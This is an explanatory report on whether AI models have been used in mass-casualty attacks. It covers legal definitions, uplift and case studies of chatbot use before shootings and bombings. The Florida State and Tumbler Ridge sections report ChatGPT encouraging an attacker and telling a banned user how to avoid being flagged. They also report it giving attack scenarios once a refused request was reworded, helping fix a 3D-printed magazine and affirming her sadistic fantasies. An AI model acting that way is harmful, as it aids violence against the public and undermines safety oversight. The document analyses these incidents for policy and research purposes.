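# Misuse of AI models in mass-casualty attacks: the documented cases and what the evidence shows

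## What the question asks

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can use for many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Governments, AI companies and terrorism researchers worry that somebody will use one to kill a large number of people. A common reassurance is that no third party, meaning no person or group outside the company that built the model, has yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties.

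Some people who carried out deadly attacks had talked to chatbots first. One was the attacker who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes her conversations with ChatGPT, drawing on her chat history. As of December 2026, nobody has shown that the deaths in most of these attacks depended on the chatbot, and nobody has publicly reported a chemical or biological attack that caused mass casualties with AI help.

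People can accept every one of those statements and still disagree about the reassurance, because it packs several conditions into one sentence.

### The four conditions

An event refutes the claim only if it meets all of these:

1. The attacker was an outside user of the model.
2. The model was a foundation model.
3. The deaths or injuries passed some threshold.
4. The model contributed causally to them.

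Suppose an engineer at an AI company plans an attack with an unreleased model available only to staff. The attack kills sixty people who would have lived if the engineer had not had the model. This case meets every condition except the one about outside users. That condition matters because people cite the claim when they argue about whether releasing models to the public is dangerous, and an attack from inside the company concerns the company's own security instead.

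Taken literally, "third party" includes governments, so an army that picked its targets with a commercial model would count. But people who make the claim usually mean criminals and terrorists. The main American state law on the subject, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, similarly excludes lawful activity of the federal government from the risks that developers must manage.

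Suppose a group steers drones into a crowd with image-recognition software that its members trained only for that job. The attack kills sixty people and would have failed without the software, but it does not meet the second condition because the software can do nothing else. California law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. The drone software meets none of these criteria. The law's duties apply to a narrower class, "frontier" models, which took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The claim about third parties has no compute threshold, so it also covers small and old models, as well as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. An attack with a small open-weight model could therefore refute the claim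 without triggering a duty to report under California's law, which only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

Suppose a man with no technical training gets stuck while preparing an attack, and a chatbot solves a problem he could not have solved alone. He then injures one passer-by. The model's help was decisive, but the event still fails the third condition because one injury does not count as mass casualties under any definition.

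The fourth condition fails for a hypothetical gunman who has hunted since childhood and settled his plan months ago. On the morning of the attack, he asks a chatbot when a concert starts, although the time is printed on his ticket, and he then kills sixty people there. He is an outside user of a foundation model and he caused mass casualties, but the chatbot's answer did not affect the outcome.

Of the four conditions, the causal one is the hardest to check. Investigators can usually establish who the attacker was and which product he used, and they can count the casualties once a threshold has been set. But to decide whether the model contributed, they have to judge what would have happened without it.

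The word "used" limits the question to cases in which a person intends the harm. This excludes accidents, such as patients dying because a clinic followed a chatbot's mistaken advice, and failures of control, in which a model does something that kills people without anyone directing it. The California Legislature kept such failures separate from weapons assistance, with one category for crimes and cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight and another for a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The boundary can blur when a person gives an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) the goal of killing people and then leaves it unsupervised, but this is still misuse because the person chose the goal.

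### How many casualties are "mass" casualties

The third condition has no single threshold, but the one in American federal law is low. The U.S. Congress' *112th Congress Public Law 265* defines "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident. The definition sets out when the Attorney General may help state and local police with an investigation rather than creating an offence, which explains why the number is small. It does not mention weapons, so killings with a knife, a van or a nerve agent all count.

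State AI laws set a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025, concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to causing more than one billion dollars of property damage. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, took its present form in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which also sets the threshold at "more than fifty people" and follows the California definition almost word for word. The governor signed S. 8828 on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

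Both states started with about twice that number. A July 2025 version of SB 53 before the California State Assembly set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York's original act used the term "critical harm" and set it at 100 or more dead or seriously injured, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An attack with seventy casualties would therefore meet the numerical test in the present texts but not in the earlier ones. Legislators chose fifty as the point where special duties should begin, and no fact about AI or attacks makes it the right threshold.

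An attack can meet the federal threshold but not the state one, or the reverse, because the federal definition counts only deaths while the state laws also count serious injuries. An attack that kills eight people and seriously wounds ten is a mass killing under federal law but falls far short of the state figure. One that kills two and seriously wounds sixty exceeds the state figure but is not a mass killing under federal law. A claim about how many mass-casualty attacks there have been, or that there have been none, means little unless the speaker gives the threshold and says whether it includes the wounded.

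The state laws also have a second requirement, which matters more for this question than the threshold of fifty. The model must also have given expert-level help with the creation or release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acted criminally without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If a man planned a shooting with a chatbot and killed two hundred people, his attack would meet none of these conditions and so would fall outside "catastrophic risk" as California and New York define it.

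### Why AI policy and terrorism research mean different things

That filter reflects AI policy more generally, where "mass casualties" usually refers to harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Part of the reason is scale, since a pathogen that spreads from person to person can in principle kill far more people than any gunman. The other part is that a language model supplies knowledge and advice, which someone trying to make a biological weapon needs far more than someone planning to attack a crowd with a knife. If a lack of expertise has been holding biological attacks back, easy access to expertise is most dangerous there. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on that assumption. Attackers may also lack equipment, materials and hands-on skill, which a chatbot cannot give them.

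Policy documents from 2025 reflect the same concern. A press release from the California State Senate quotes the state's working group on frontier models, which found growing evidence that foundation models contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks from novices. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, linked SB 53's focus on catastrophe to growing evidence of risk, especially from AI-assisted biological weapons. Both sources refer to evidence about what models might enable, and neither reports an attack.

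Terrorism researchers take a wider view of the danger because they start from what attackers do, and attackers mostly use guns, knives, vehicles and home-made bombs. Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* summarizes a 2025 report by Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. Hall discussed research on targets, ways of avoiding surveillance, deadlier knife attacks, and chemical and biological agents. He thought chemical and biological attacks were the least likely to work, since the attacker would still need prior expertise and a laboratory. He expected gains that "may be incremental rather than dramatic", and more for lone attackers than for organized groups. He also called the whole matter "purely theoretical" because of the lack of cases, but later attacks have made that judgment out of date. The press also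 uses the term broadly. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* lists a stabbing by a 16-year-old in Finland among its "mass casualty events", though this is an aggregator's account that misdates at least one attack and should be treated with caution.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference in usage. A biosecurity specialist who says AI has never been misused in a mass-casualty attack and a terrorism researcher who says it has happened several times may be looking at the same list of events.

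### Operational use, uplift and the counterfactual

Operational use is one of three terms that help with the causal condition. It means using a model to prepare or carry out an attack, as distinct from making propaganda. The term describes what the attacker did with the model and leaves open whether this helped. The gunman who asked a chatbot about the concert made trivial operational use of it.

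Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model, compared with what the same person could do without it. For a group of people attempting a task one can write it as a difference:

uplift = (share who succeed with the model) − (share who succeed without it)

Researchers might measure a model's uplift by randomly dividing 200 novices, people without training in the relevant work, into two groups of 100. Both groups may search the internet, and one may also use the model. If 10 people succeed with the internet alone and 25 succeed with both, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The result depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. If that group had no internet access, perhaps only 2 would succeed, and the same model would seem to add 23 points, even though some of that increase would come from the internet.

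The counterfactual is what would have happened in a particular attack if the attacker had not had the model, whereas uplift describes the model's effect across a group of people. The attacker might have given up, gone ahead and hurt fewer people, or found the same information through a search engine and killed just as many. No one can observe which of these would have happened.

Group figures can reduce the uncertainty. In the invented experiment, if we assume that the model never turned a success into a failure, about 15 of the 25 successes in the model group depended on it and about 10 did not, but we cannot identify which. An investigator considering one of those 25 people could put the chance that the model was necessary at 60 percent, but only if the investigator knew nothing else about the person and the person resembled the volunteers. A real attacker may be far more determined than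 a volunteer, or already experienced.

SB 53 contains its own counterfactual test. The California Legislature excluded risks from information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This test is easier to apply than the question about the attacker, because one can check whether information is public without knowing what anyone was thinking. The two tests can give different results. A fact in a specialist journal is public, but an attacker who would never have found or understood the journal would not have had the fact without the model. The law also requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, but its definitions give no test for "materially". Reasonable people could disagree about whether a chatbot materially contributed if all it did was save the killer a week.

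Conversations with a chatbot can change what a person wants to do without changing what he is able to do, and uplift does not cover this kind of contribution. Hall, in Computer Weekly's summary, described the possibility of "a closed loop of terrorist radicalisation" for lonely people whom nobody else contradicts. If such a person carries out an attack that he would otherwise have abandoned, the model has helped cause the deaths without providing any uplift. This is even harder to show, because it requires judging what the person would have wanted without the chatbot.

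### Three kinds of evidence

Incidents are the most direct evidence that misuse occurs. They can establish operational use, sometimes in detail, but the strength of the evidence depends on its source. A chat log records what the user asked and how the chatbot answered. A lawsuit contains one side's allegations, and a company's statement comes from a party with an interest in the outcome. Even a complete log usually doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A chatbot's part in an attack also becomes public only if somebody searches the attacker's devices or the company discloses the account. The new laws in California and New York will not entirely solve this problem, because both states exempt developers' reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws.

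Researchers test what models will say by giving them dangerous requests or expert-level questions and scoring whether they refuse and whether their answers are correct. These tests involve no actual attack, and they don't measure whether a person could act on the answers. According to Computer Weekly, the first International AI Safety Report, the work of nearly 100 experts, found that new models could write step-by-step guides to making pathogens and toxins that surpassed PhD-level expertise, but called their practical usefulness to novices uncertain.

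Experiments address that uncertainty by giving the same task to people with and without a model and comparing the results. One such trial had novices do laboratory work. Of the three kinds of evidence, only experiments measure uplift directly, but their conditions differ from those of a real attack. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills. Volunteers working under supervision for a fixed time may do worse than someone with a grievance and a year to work on it, or better than someone who has to work alone and in secret. The results also apply only to the models the participants used, which developers replace within months.

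## Three answers in dispute

People who know the same incidents and tests give three answers. Some say that the feared kind of attack has not happened and that the threat is overstated. Others say such an attack has already happened. A third group thinks that the lack of a catastrophe shows very little so far, and that precautions should not wait for one.

### The threat is overstated

In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025) uses the phrase "purely theoretical" while setting out an argument others might make against legislating on AI, though Computer Weekly reported it as his own verdict on the threat. "Some will say, plausibly, that there is nothing new to see," he writes, since terrorists will exploit generative AI as they exploit vans. On that view, Parliament has no reason to extend the criminal law to cover theoretical uses, and the absence of AI-enabled attacks "could suggest the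 whole issue is overblown". A few paragraphs later, Hall gives the case against waiting. The internet changed terrorism and lawmakers took years to respond, so they should face the risk from AI now.

Hall himself calls it "an open question" how much practical help current models can give someone planning an attack. A chatbot could make complicated instructions easier to follow and take the place of a human adviser. But models make things up, their guardrails take time to get around, and attackers may not want to discuss their plans on a company's servers. Hall expects this concern about servers to deter attackers only "until offline models are readily available". Computer Weekly also applied his remark that AI's effectiveness "has been doubted" to chemical and biological agents, but Hall was writing about code for cyberattacks.

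Hall knew of only one case worldwide in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack with the person planning it. Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot called Sarai that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it replied, "That's very wise". He later took a crossbow into the grounds of Windsor Castle, where police arrested him. A court sentenced him to nine years for treason.

That count of one was published in July 2025 but is probably older. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) explains that he normally gives the government a draft in November, and he regrets how late the previous report came out. If he kept to his usual practice, he wrote about AI before January 2025, when a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. HeadTopics reports that the perpetrator allegedly planned that attack with some help from ChatGPT. The lack of cases in Hall's report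 would therefore reflect the situation in late 2024. In the 2026 report, Hall complains that "slow law lags behind fast tech", which suggests he does not think the issue is overblown.

Terrorism researchers writing in the journal *CTC Sentinel* in May 2026 had newer cases to consider but were still sceptical. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, a reply in the same journal, summarises their conclusion as being that generative AI offers terrorists efficiency rather than transformation. Their argument rests on the idea of an affordance, which is what a tool lets a particular user do, whatever its makers intended. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA used in its bombs a cheap timer sold to remind motorists when their parking ran out.

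To predict whether terrorists will adopt a technology, the researchers ask what it can do for them, how easily they can get and use it, and what effect it achieves. Generative AI is easy to get. It also speeds up propaganda and research, but attackers could already study a target from a laptop, using maps and published images. Its effect on recruitment is doubtful, because people resist persuasion and extremists have to compete for attention with everyone else who can now mass-produce content. The researchers find little evidence that attackers could feasibly use AI to develop a previously unknown method of attack. Chemical and biological weapons still take a great deal of skill. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in them in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never demonstrated a serious operational capability.

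Past warnings are an important part of this argument. Politicians worried for years after 2001 about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and in 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization, while attackers have continued to kill people with knives and vehicles. The researchers argue that terrorists adopt new communication technology early but mostly attack with what is cheap, reliable and at hand. False alarms also use up money and attention, and the fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

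Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* gives some support to the researchers' emphasis on skill. Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse toward the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because the fighting had killed so many of the engineers who made them. The group had lost practical know-how that people learn by doing the work and that written instructions convey badly. The same case could also support the opposite conclusion, that a patient AI adviser is most useful to a group that has just lost its experts. Broekaert and Clarke take a position between the camps. They think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe and the likelier ones only moderately more severe, but that small gains in efficiency can compound over time.

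The affordance argument is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will soon give terrorists exotic weapons, but less of a reason to discount chatbots altogether, because they are themselves cheap, easy to use and familiar.

### It has already happened

Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, disagrees with the sceptics. He accepts nearly all of the affordance reasoning but thinks it supports a conclusion its proponents did not intend. An open-weight model that has had its tendency to refuse removed and runs on a private computer is cheap, adaptable and hard to detect, and no company can log the conversations or close the account. Such a model would also remove the deterrent that Hall thought would last until offline models arrived.

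This shows that models stripped of their safeguards would suit terrorists, but not that terrorists have used them. The attackers HeadTopics names in its account of the AI evidence at the Southport Inquiry allegedly used OpenAI's ordinary service.

Hadley's claim that the harm is already here rests on incidents. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), issued on July 1, calls terrorist exploitation of AI "no longer hypothetical" and cites more than 30 public cases linked to more than 70 deaths. It also cites a benchmark in which about a third of the models' responses gave usable help beyond a web search. The accompanying report, as quoted in The National, calls the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025 "an early, lethal example" of AI as an operational assistant.

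The usual objection is that the attackers could have found the same information with a search engine. Hadley replies that people who make this objection are imagining one decisive disclosure, a paragraph that enables somebody to build a device who otherwise couldn't. Hadley argues that a model might never supply that paragraph and still help a man who is radicalizing alone, because "small nudges compound" over a long exchange. The model might sharpen his reasons for choosing a target, correct a mistake, talk him out of a hesitation, or treat his project as serious.

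This widens the definition of help to include changing what a person wants to do, which is the hardest contribution to prove. Klein, of the counter-extremism organization Moonshot, told DW that there "isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causally creating more terrorists", although she thinks it can validate grievances and shorten the path to violence. Her view supports Hadley on the mechanism but doesn't show that it has increased the number of attackers.

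Hadley also thinks the known cases understate the problem. Arrests and prosecutions that mention an AI model reflect what people did months or years earlier, and they cover only conduct that led to a charge. That seems right, but a list of known cases can be too short and still include attacks in which the chatbot made no difference.

In November 2026 Hadley testified to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after the murder of three girls at a dance class in July 2024. Hadley said that chatbots were becoming attack coaches and that their safety measures were often a thin veneer. HeadTopics reported that AI had directly assisted extremists in planning attacks, "resulting in" more than 70 deaths. Tech Against Terrorism had said in July that the cases were "linked to" those deaths, a weaker claim that leaves open whether the chatbot helped.

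Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told the inquiry that the large number of cases involving ChatGPT did not surprise him, because it is by far the most widely used chatbot. This is reasonable, since if half of all young men used a chatbot, one would expect roughly half of young male attackers to have used one too, even if it had never helped any of them. But his point leaves open what the chatbot told them. OpenAI also treats the danger as real. According to the same account, it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 about credible and imminent attack planning.

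A person can accept that AI has contributed to killing and still deny that the feared catastrophe has arrived. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, she describes how the group used AI to make itself deadlier, but writes that such cases "have not yet reached the catastrophic threshold".

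### The absence of a catastrophe shows little

The precautionary answer mostly concerns biological and chemical weapons. Its scientific background is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In a passage that appears in ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, the report says that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm", because the systems combine complex information from the internet and tailor it to the user's purpose. The effect on real-world risk remains uncertain, as in the first edition, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

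Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treated the uncertainty as a reason for precaution. They added safeguards against biological misuse to models they released in 2025, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

This reverses the burden of proof in the argument that Hall described, in which anyone who wants a new criminal offence must first show that current law is inadequate. A developer would instead add the safeguard unless it can show that the model is harmless. One could oppose the offence and still favour the filter, because a new offence can send people to prison, while a filter mostly inconveniences them.

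Why not wait for a case? One reason is that models good enough to cause this worry are new and the attacks in question are rare. Suppose that mass-casualty biological attacks used to happen once every twenty years on average, and that AI has doubled the rate. Even then, about three out of four three-year periods would pass without an attack. Three quiet years would therefore be poor evidence that AI had changed nothing. (The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that attacks occur independently.)

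The other reason is that the two possible mistakes differ greatly in cost. A precaution is worth taking, on this reasoning, if

(reduction in the chance of an attack) × (harm the attack would do) > (cost of the precaution)

If an attack would kill 100,000 people, a safeguard that lowers its yearly chance by 1 in 10,000 saves ten lives a year on average. That would justify a fair amount of engineering work and some wrongly refused questions from biologists, even though the safeguard would almost certainly never visibly prevent anything. Safeguards also take time to build, so a government or company that waits for the first attack may have none ready for the second. In a statement carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, warns of a gap between the pace of the technology and people's ability to implement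 effective safeguards.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is made up, and nobody knows the true value for actual safeguards. If the imagined harm is large enough, almost any precaution passes the test, including a very bad one, which is why the sceptics bring up Iraq. I think the precautionary case survives this objection only for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. A company can remove a filter from its own chatbot if the fear proves unfounded. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so testing such a model before release is the more cautious choice.

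Hadley accepts that work on catastrophe is legitimate but complains that speculative scenarios take up attention and budgets while AI is already assisting violent people. The *CTC Sentinel* sceptics make almost the same argument, but they also count much of AI-enabled terrorism as speculative.

### Where the answers part

Behind these positions there are four separate disagreements.

1. People disagree about what counts as a case. Hall counted one, and Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 30 by July 2026. Some of the difference comes from new incidents and some from the definition. Hall was looking for chatbots that had conversed about attack planning, in a report on terrorism law, whereas Tech Against Terrorism also includes mass violence outside terrorism.

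2. They disagree about whether the model made a difference. The sceptics look for something the attacker could not otherwise have done. Hadley also counts speed, reliability and encouragement, so he and the sceptics could read the same chat log, agree on every fact in it, and still disagree about whether the model contributed.

3. They disagree about what the absence of a catastrophe shows. To the sceptics it resembles the long wait for a terrorist cyberattack. To those who favour precaution, the wait has been too short to mean much. Which of them is right depends on how many attacks one should have expected by now, and on how many more one should have expected if AI were helping.

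4. They disagree about whether measured uplift is large. Hall expected gains that were probably incremental, and Bengio and colleagues are unsure how much the models' abilities matter in practice. Hadley's benchmark grades the answers that models give rather than what people can do with them. Large gains among novices doing realistic tasks would count heavily against the view that the threat is overstated, while small gains would leave open what a more skilled or more determined person could do.

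## Shootings, bombings and stabbings by individuals who used chatbots

Between January 2025 and February 2026, at least five people in the United States, Canada and Finland carried out, or are accused of carrying out, an attack after consulting a chatbot. Journalists have read large parts of the chat history for two of the attacks, at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge. For the other three, most of what is publicly known about the conversations comes from police, prosecutors and court documents.

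### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On January 1, 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a suicidal man with years of military service, died, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police disclosed within a week that he had used ChatGPT. According to Mother Jones, he wanted feedback on using explosives and evading surveillance. Because he died, no criminal trial has tested the evidence.

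OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information "already publicly available on the internet" and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. This may well be accurate, but it doesn't show how long the man would have needed to find and understand the same information by himself. California later included a similar test of public availability in SB 53.

Less is known about the case in Palm Springs, California, where a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic on May 17, 2025. It killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Federal prosecutors charged a second man, Daniel Park, with supplying material for the bomb. In the complaint against Park, the FBI cited records from an AI chat application that showed Bartkus researching explosives. The authorities did not name the application, so outsiders cannot tell which model he used or whether it refused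 any of his requests. Park died in custody a few weeks after his arrest, before he could be tried.

### Florida State University

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police wounded and captured Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student, who has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder.

Published counts of the injured differ. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) reports six, WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) reports five, and Futurism's *The Florida Mass Shooter's Conversations With ChatGPT* reports seven. Prosecutors have brought seven charges of attempted murder, but attempted murder doesn't require an injury, so the charges don't establish how many people were hurt. A count of seven could also be six injured victims plus Ikner himself.

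Ikner's use of ChatGPT is unusually well documented because the local State Attorney's Office gave the conversations to the press. WLRN reports more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT since March 2024, while Mother Jones reports that he sent more than 6,600. The figures are compatible if WLRN's count includes ChatGPT's replies.

Dozens of the conversations show a lonely, aggrieved and suicidal young man preoccupied with extremist violence. ChatGPT responded sympathetically to his despair and suggested crisis hotlines and other support. The night before the attack, he told ChatGPT he believed God had given up on him. The next morning, over nearly three hours, he asked eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings. He asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT answered every question in detail and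 encouraged him to continue.

Ikner's last question to ChatGPT was about operating his shotgun, and the shooting began about three minutes later. The shotgun failed, so he killed with a pistol, which he had also discussed with ChatGPT.

Within a day, the same user had talked about suicide, mass shooters, a particular building and a loaded weapon. The combination was the warning sign, since hunters and new gun owners ask many of the same questions about firearms, and a prospective student might ask when the student union is busy. OpenAI has said that after learning of the attack in late April 2025, it identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and then gave the information to police.

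Ikner's criminal trial will begin on June 8, 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. In October 2026 his lawyers asked the state to hand over whatever it has gathered about ChatGPT, including anything that might help him on guilt or punishment. The defence could therefore rely on the same ChatGPT conversations as the victims' families.

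Those families are suing OpenAI. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1487* (2026) dates the first federal lawsuit to May 10, 2026, about a month after Florida's attorney general announced an investigation of the company. The attorney general soon made it a criminal investigation, and the state filed its own suit in June.

OpenAI has answered the families with several arguments. In October it asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The company also argued that ChatGPT is not a product, which matters because American law can hold the maker of a defective product liable even if the maker was not careless. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes another filing, in which OpenAI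 said that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports one widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

### Pirkkala

On May 20, 2025, a teenage boy stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. CNN reported, based on court documents, that he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to Mother Jones. Finnish authorities counted hundreds of queries, including some about stabbing tactics, concealing evidence and earlier mass killings.

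OpenAI has not commented publicly on the case and did not answer Mother Jones' questions about it. The court documents show what the boy was looking for, but the published summaries give little idea of how ChatGPT responded, including how many queries it refused, if any. The Pirkkala case is therefore good evidence of operational use, though it reveals little about the quality of the help.

### Tumbler Ridge and the account OpenAI banned

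The deadliest of the five attacks took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then drove to the local secondary school and killed five pupils, aged 12 and 13, and an educational assistant. She shot herself as police closed in. The authorities said 27 people were injured, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA man arrested for assisting in deadly B.C., Canada school shooting* (2026).

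OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months before the attack. In June 2025 its automated system flagged her account for conversations about gun violence, and staff reviewed it. Some wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold for doing so, and OpenAI did not report her. The Wall Street Journal revealed this after the attack, and OpenAI confirmed it.

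Ten days after the shooting, OpenAI explained why it had not alerted police when it banned the shooter's account. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" and had not seen one. OpenAI also said that reporting too many users would invade their privacy and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

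Those drawbacks are real. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms. But a threshold that required an "imminent" threat was poorly suited to this case. The attack came eight months after the ban, and according to the FBI, Van Rootselaar was still discussing possible targets two months after the ban. A company that refers only imminent threats will not refer people who plan slowly, even when it correctly judges them to be dangerous.

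OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this criticism. On February 26 its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had made its criteria more flexible. She wrote that they now cover users who pose an imminent risk but have not discussed "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under the new criteria. She also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

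Van Rootselaar's own account partly shows how clear the warning was in June 2025. *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (Mother Jones, September 2026) describes how she later told ChatGPT about the ban. She said she had specified a famous real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, but claimed that the scenario had not been real. If her description is accurate, the reviewers had a named place and a named attacker, though they might have taken the conversation for fiction.

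The victims' lawyers allege that the reviewers did not take it for fiction. As Bond reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they claim that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to the lawsuits, the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. One complaint alleges this "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand.

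Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He also denied that political or public-relations factors played any part, though the two sides agree on what was decided.

It is much less certain that a call to the police would have prevented the attack. Officers had been to the family's home in 2023, after Van Rootselaar started a fire there, and at one point they had confiscated guns from the home and later returned them. The authorities say she did not use those guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily, and the game platform Roblox had banned her over a game that simulated a shooting spree. A referral from OpenAI would have added a recent and specific warning to this history, but the police might not have acted on it.

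### The second account

Soon after the ban, Van Rootselaar began using a second ChatGPT account, which she kept until the day of the attack. O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but that the company found this account only after her name became public. OpenAI gave the account to the police and at first disclosed nothing about its contents.

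Mother Jones was the first to describe the contents of Van Rootselaar's chat history. The magazine's reporter reviewed material from it and spoke to three sources with knowledge of the matter. He reported in September that ChatGPT had explained to Van Rootselaar, who was already banned, why OpenAI's systems had flagged her, and had then advised her on how to avoid being flagged again.

In August 2025 she asked for a scenario in which she attacked a college campus. ChatGPT refused, but produced one when she reworded the request. Its answer described where her chosen weapon would be effective and estimated how many people it might hit. In their last exchange, on the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of earlier school shootings, and ChatGPT replied with published FBI research and well-known examples.

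A second article, which Mother Jones published in November 2026, reports that Van Rootselaar repeatedly asked ChatGPT about building and using firearms between June 2025 and February 2026. She uploaded a photograph of a high-capacity magazine that she had 3D-printed and marked with her name, and ChatGPT called it "super cute". When the magazine later malfunctioned, ChatGPT suggested a cause and offered to work out a better design. In December it declined, on safety grounds, to help her choose a material for another printed part, but it recommended one when she tried again.

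According to the same article, ChatGPT also affirmed Van Rootselaar's view of herself as immoral, sadistic and fixated on death, and at her request wrote hypothetical descriptions of her torturing victims during a mass shooting. British Columbia's departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, called the new details "deeply disturbing", according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

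OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's detailed questions for either article. It has said that it has a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist violence and has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. It denies the claims in the lawsuits.

The magazine's account warrants some caution because a reporter chose the excerpts from a very long record and several of his sources are anonymous. The magazine also discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. However, the articles quote specific, dated exchanges, which OpenAI could contest if they were invented.

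It is still unclear whether the rifle magazine that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar fix was in the rifle at the school, because Canadian authorities have not released details of the weapons. Sources told the publication that she used a shotgun and a modified semiautomatic rifle, and that some of her tactics resembled ones she had discussed with ChatGPT.

### An alleged accomplice

In October 2026 it emerged that Van Rootselaar may also have had human help. The FBI arrested James Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, who allegedly talked to Van Rootselaar every day on the messaging platform Discord in the six months before the attack. Bryant uses female pronouns and goes by Melody, according to her lawyer.

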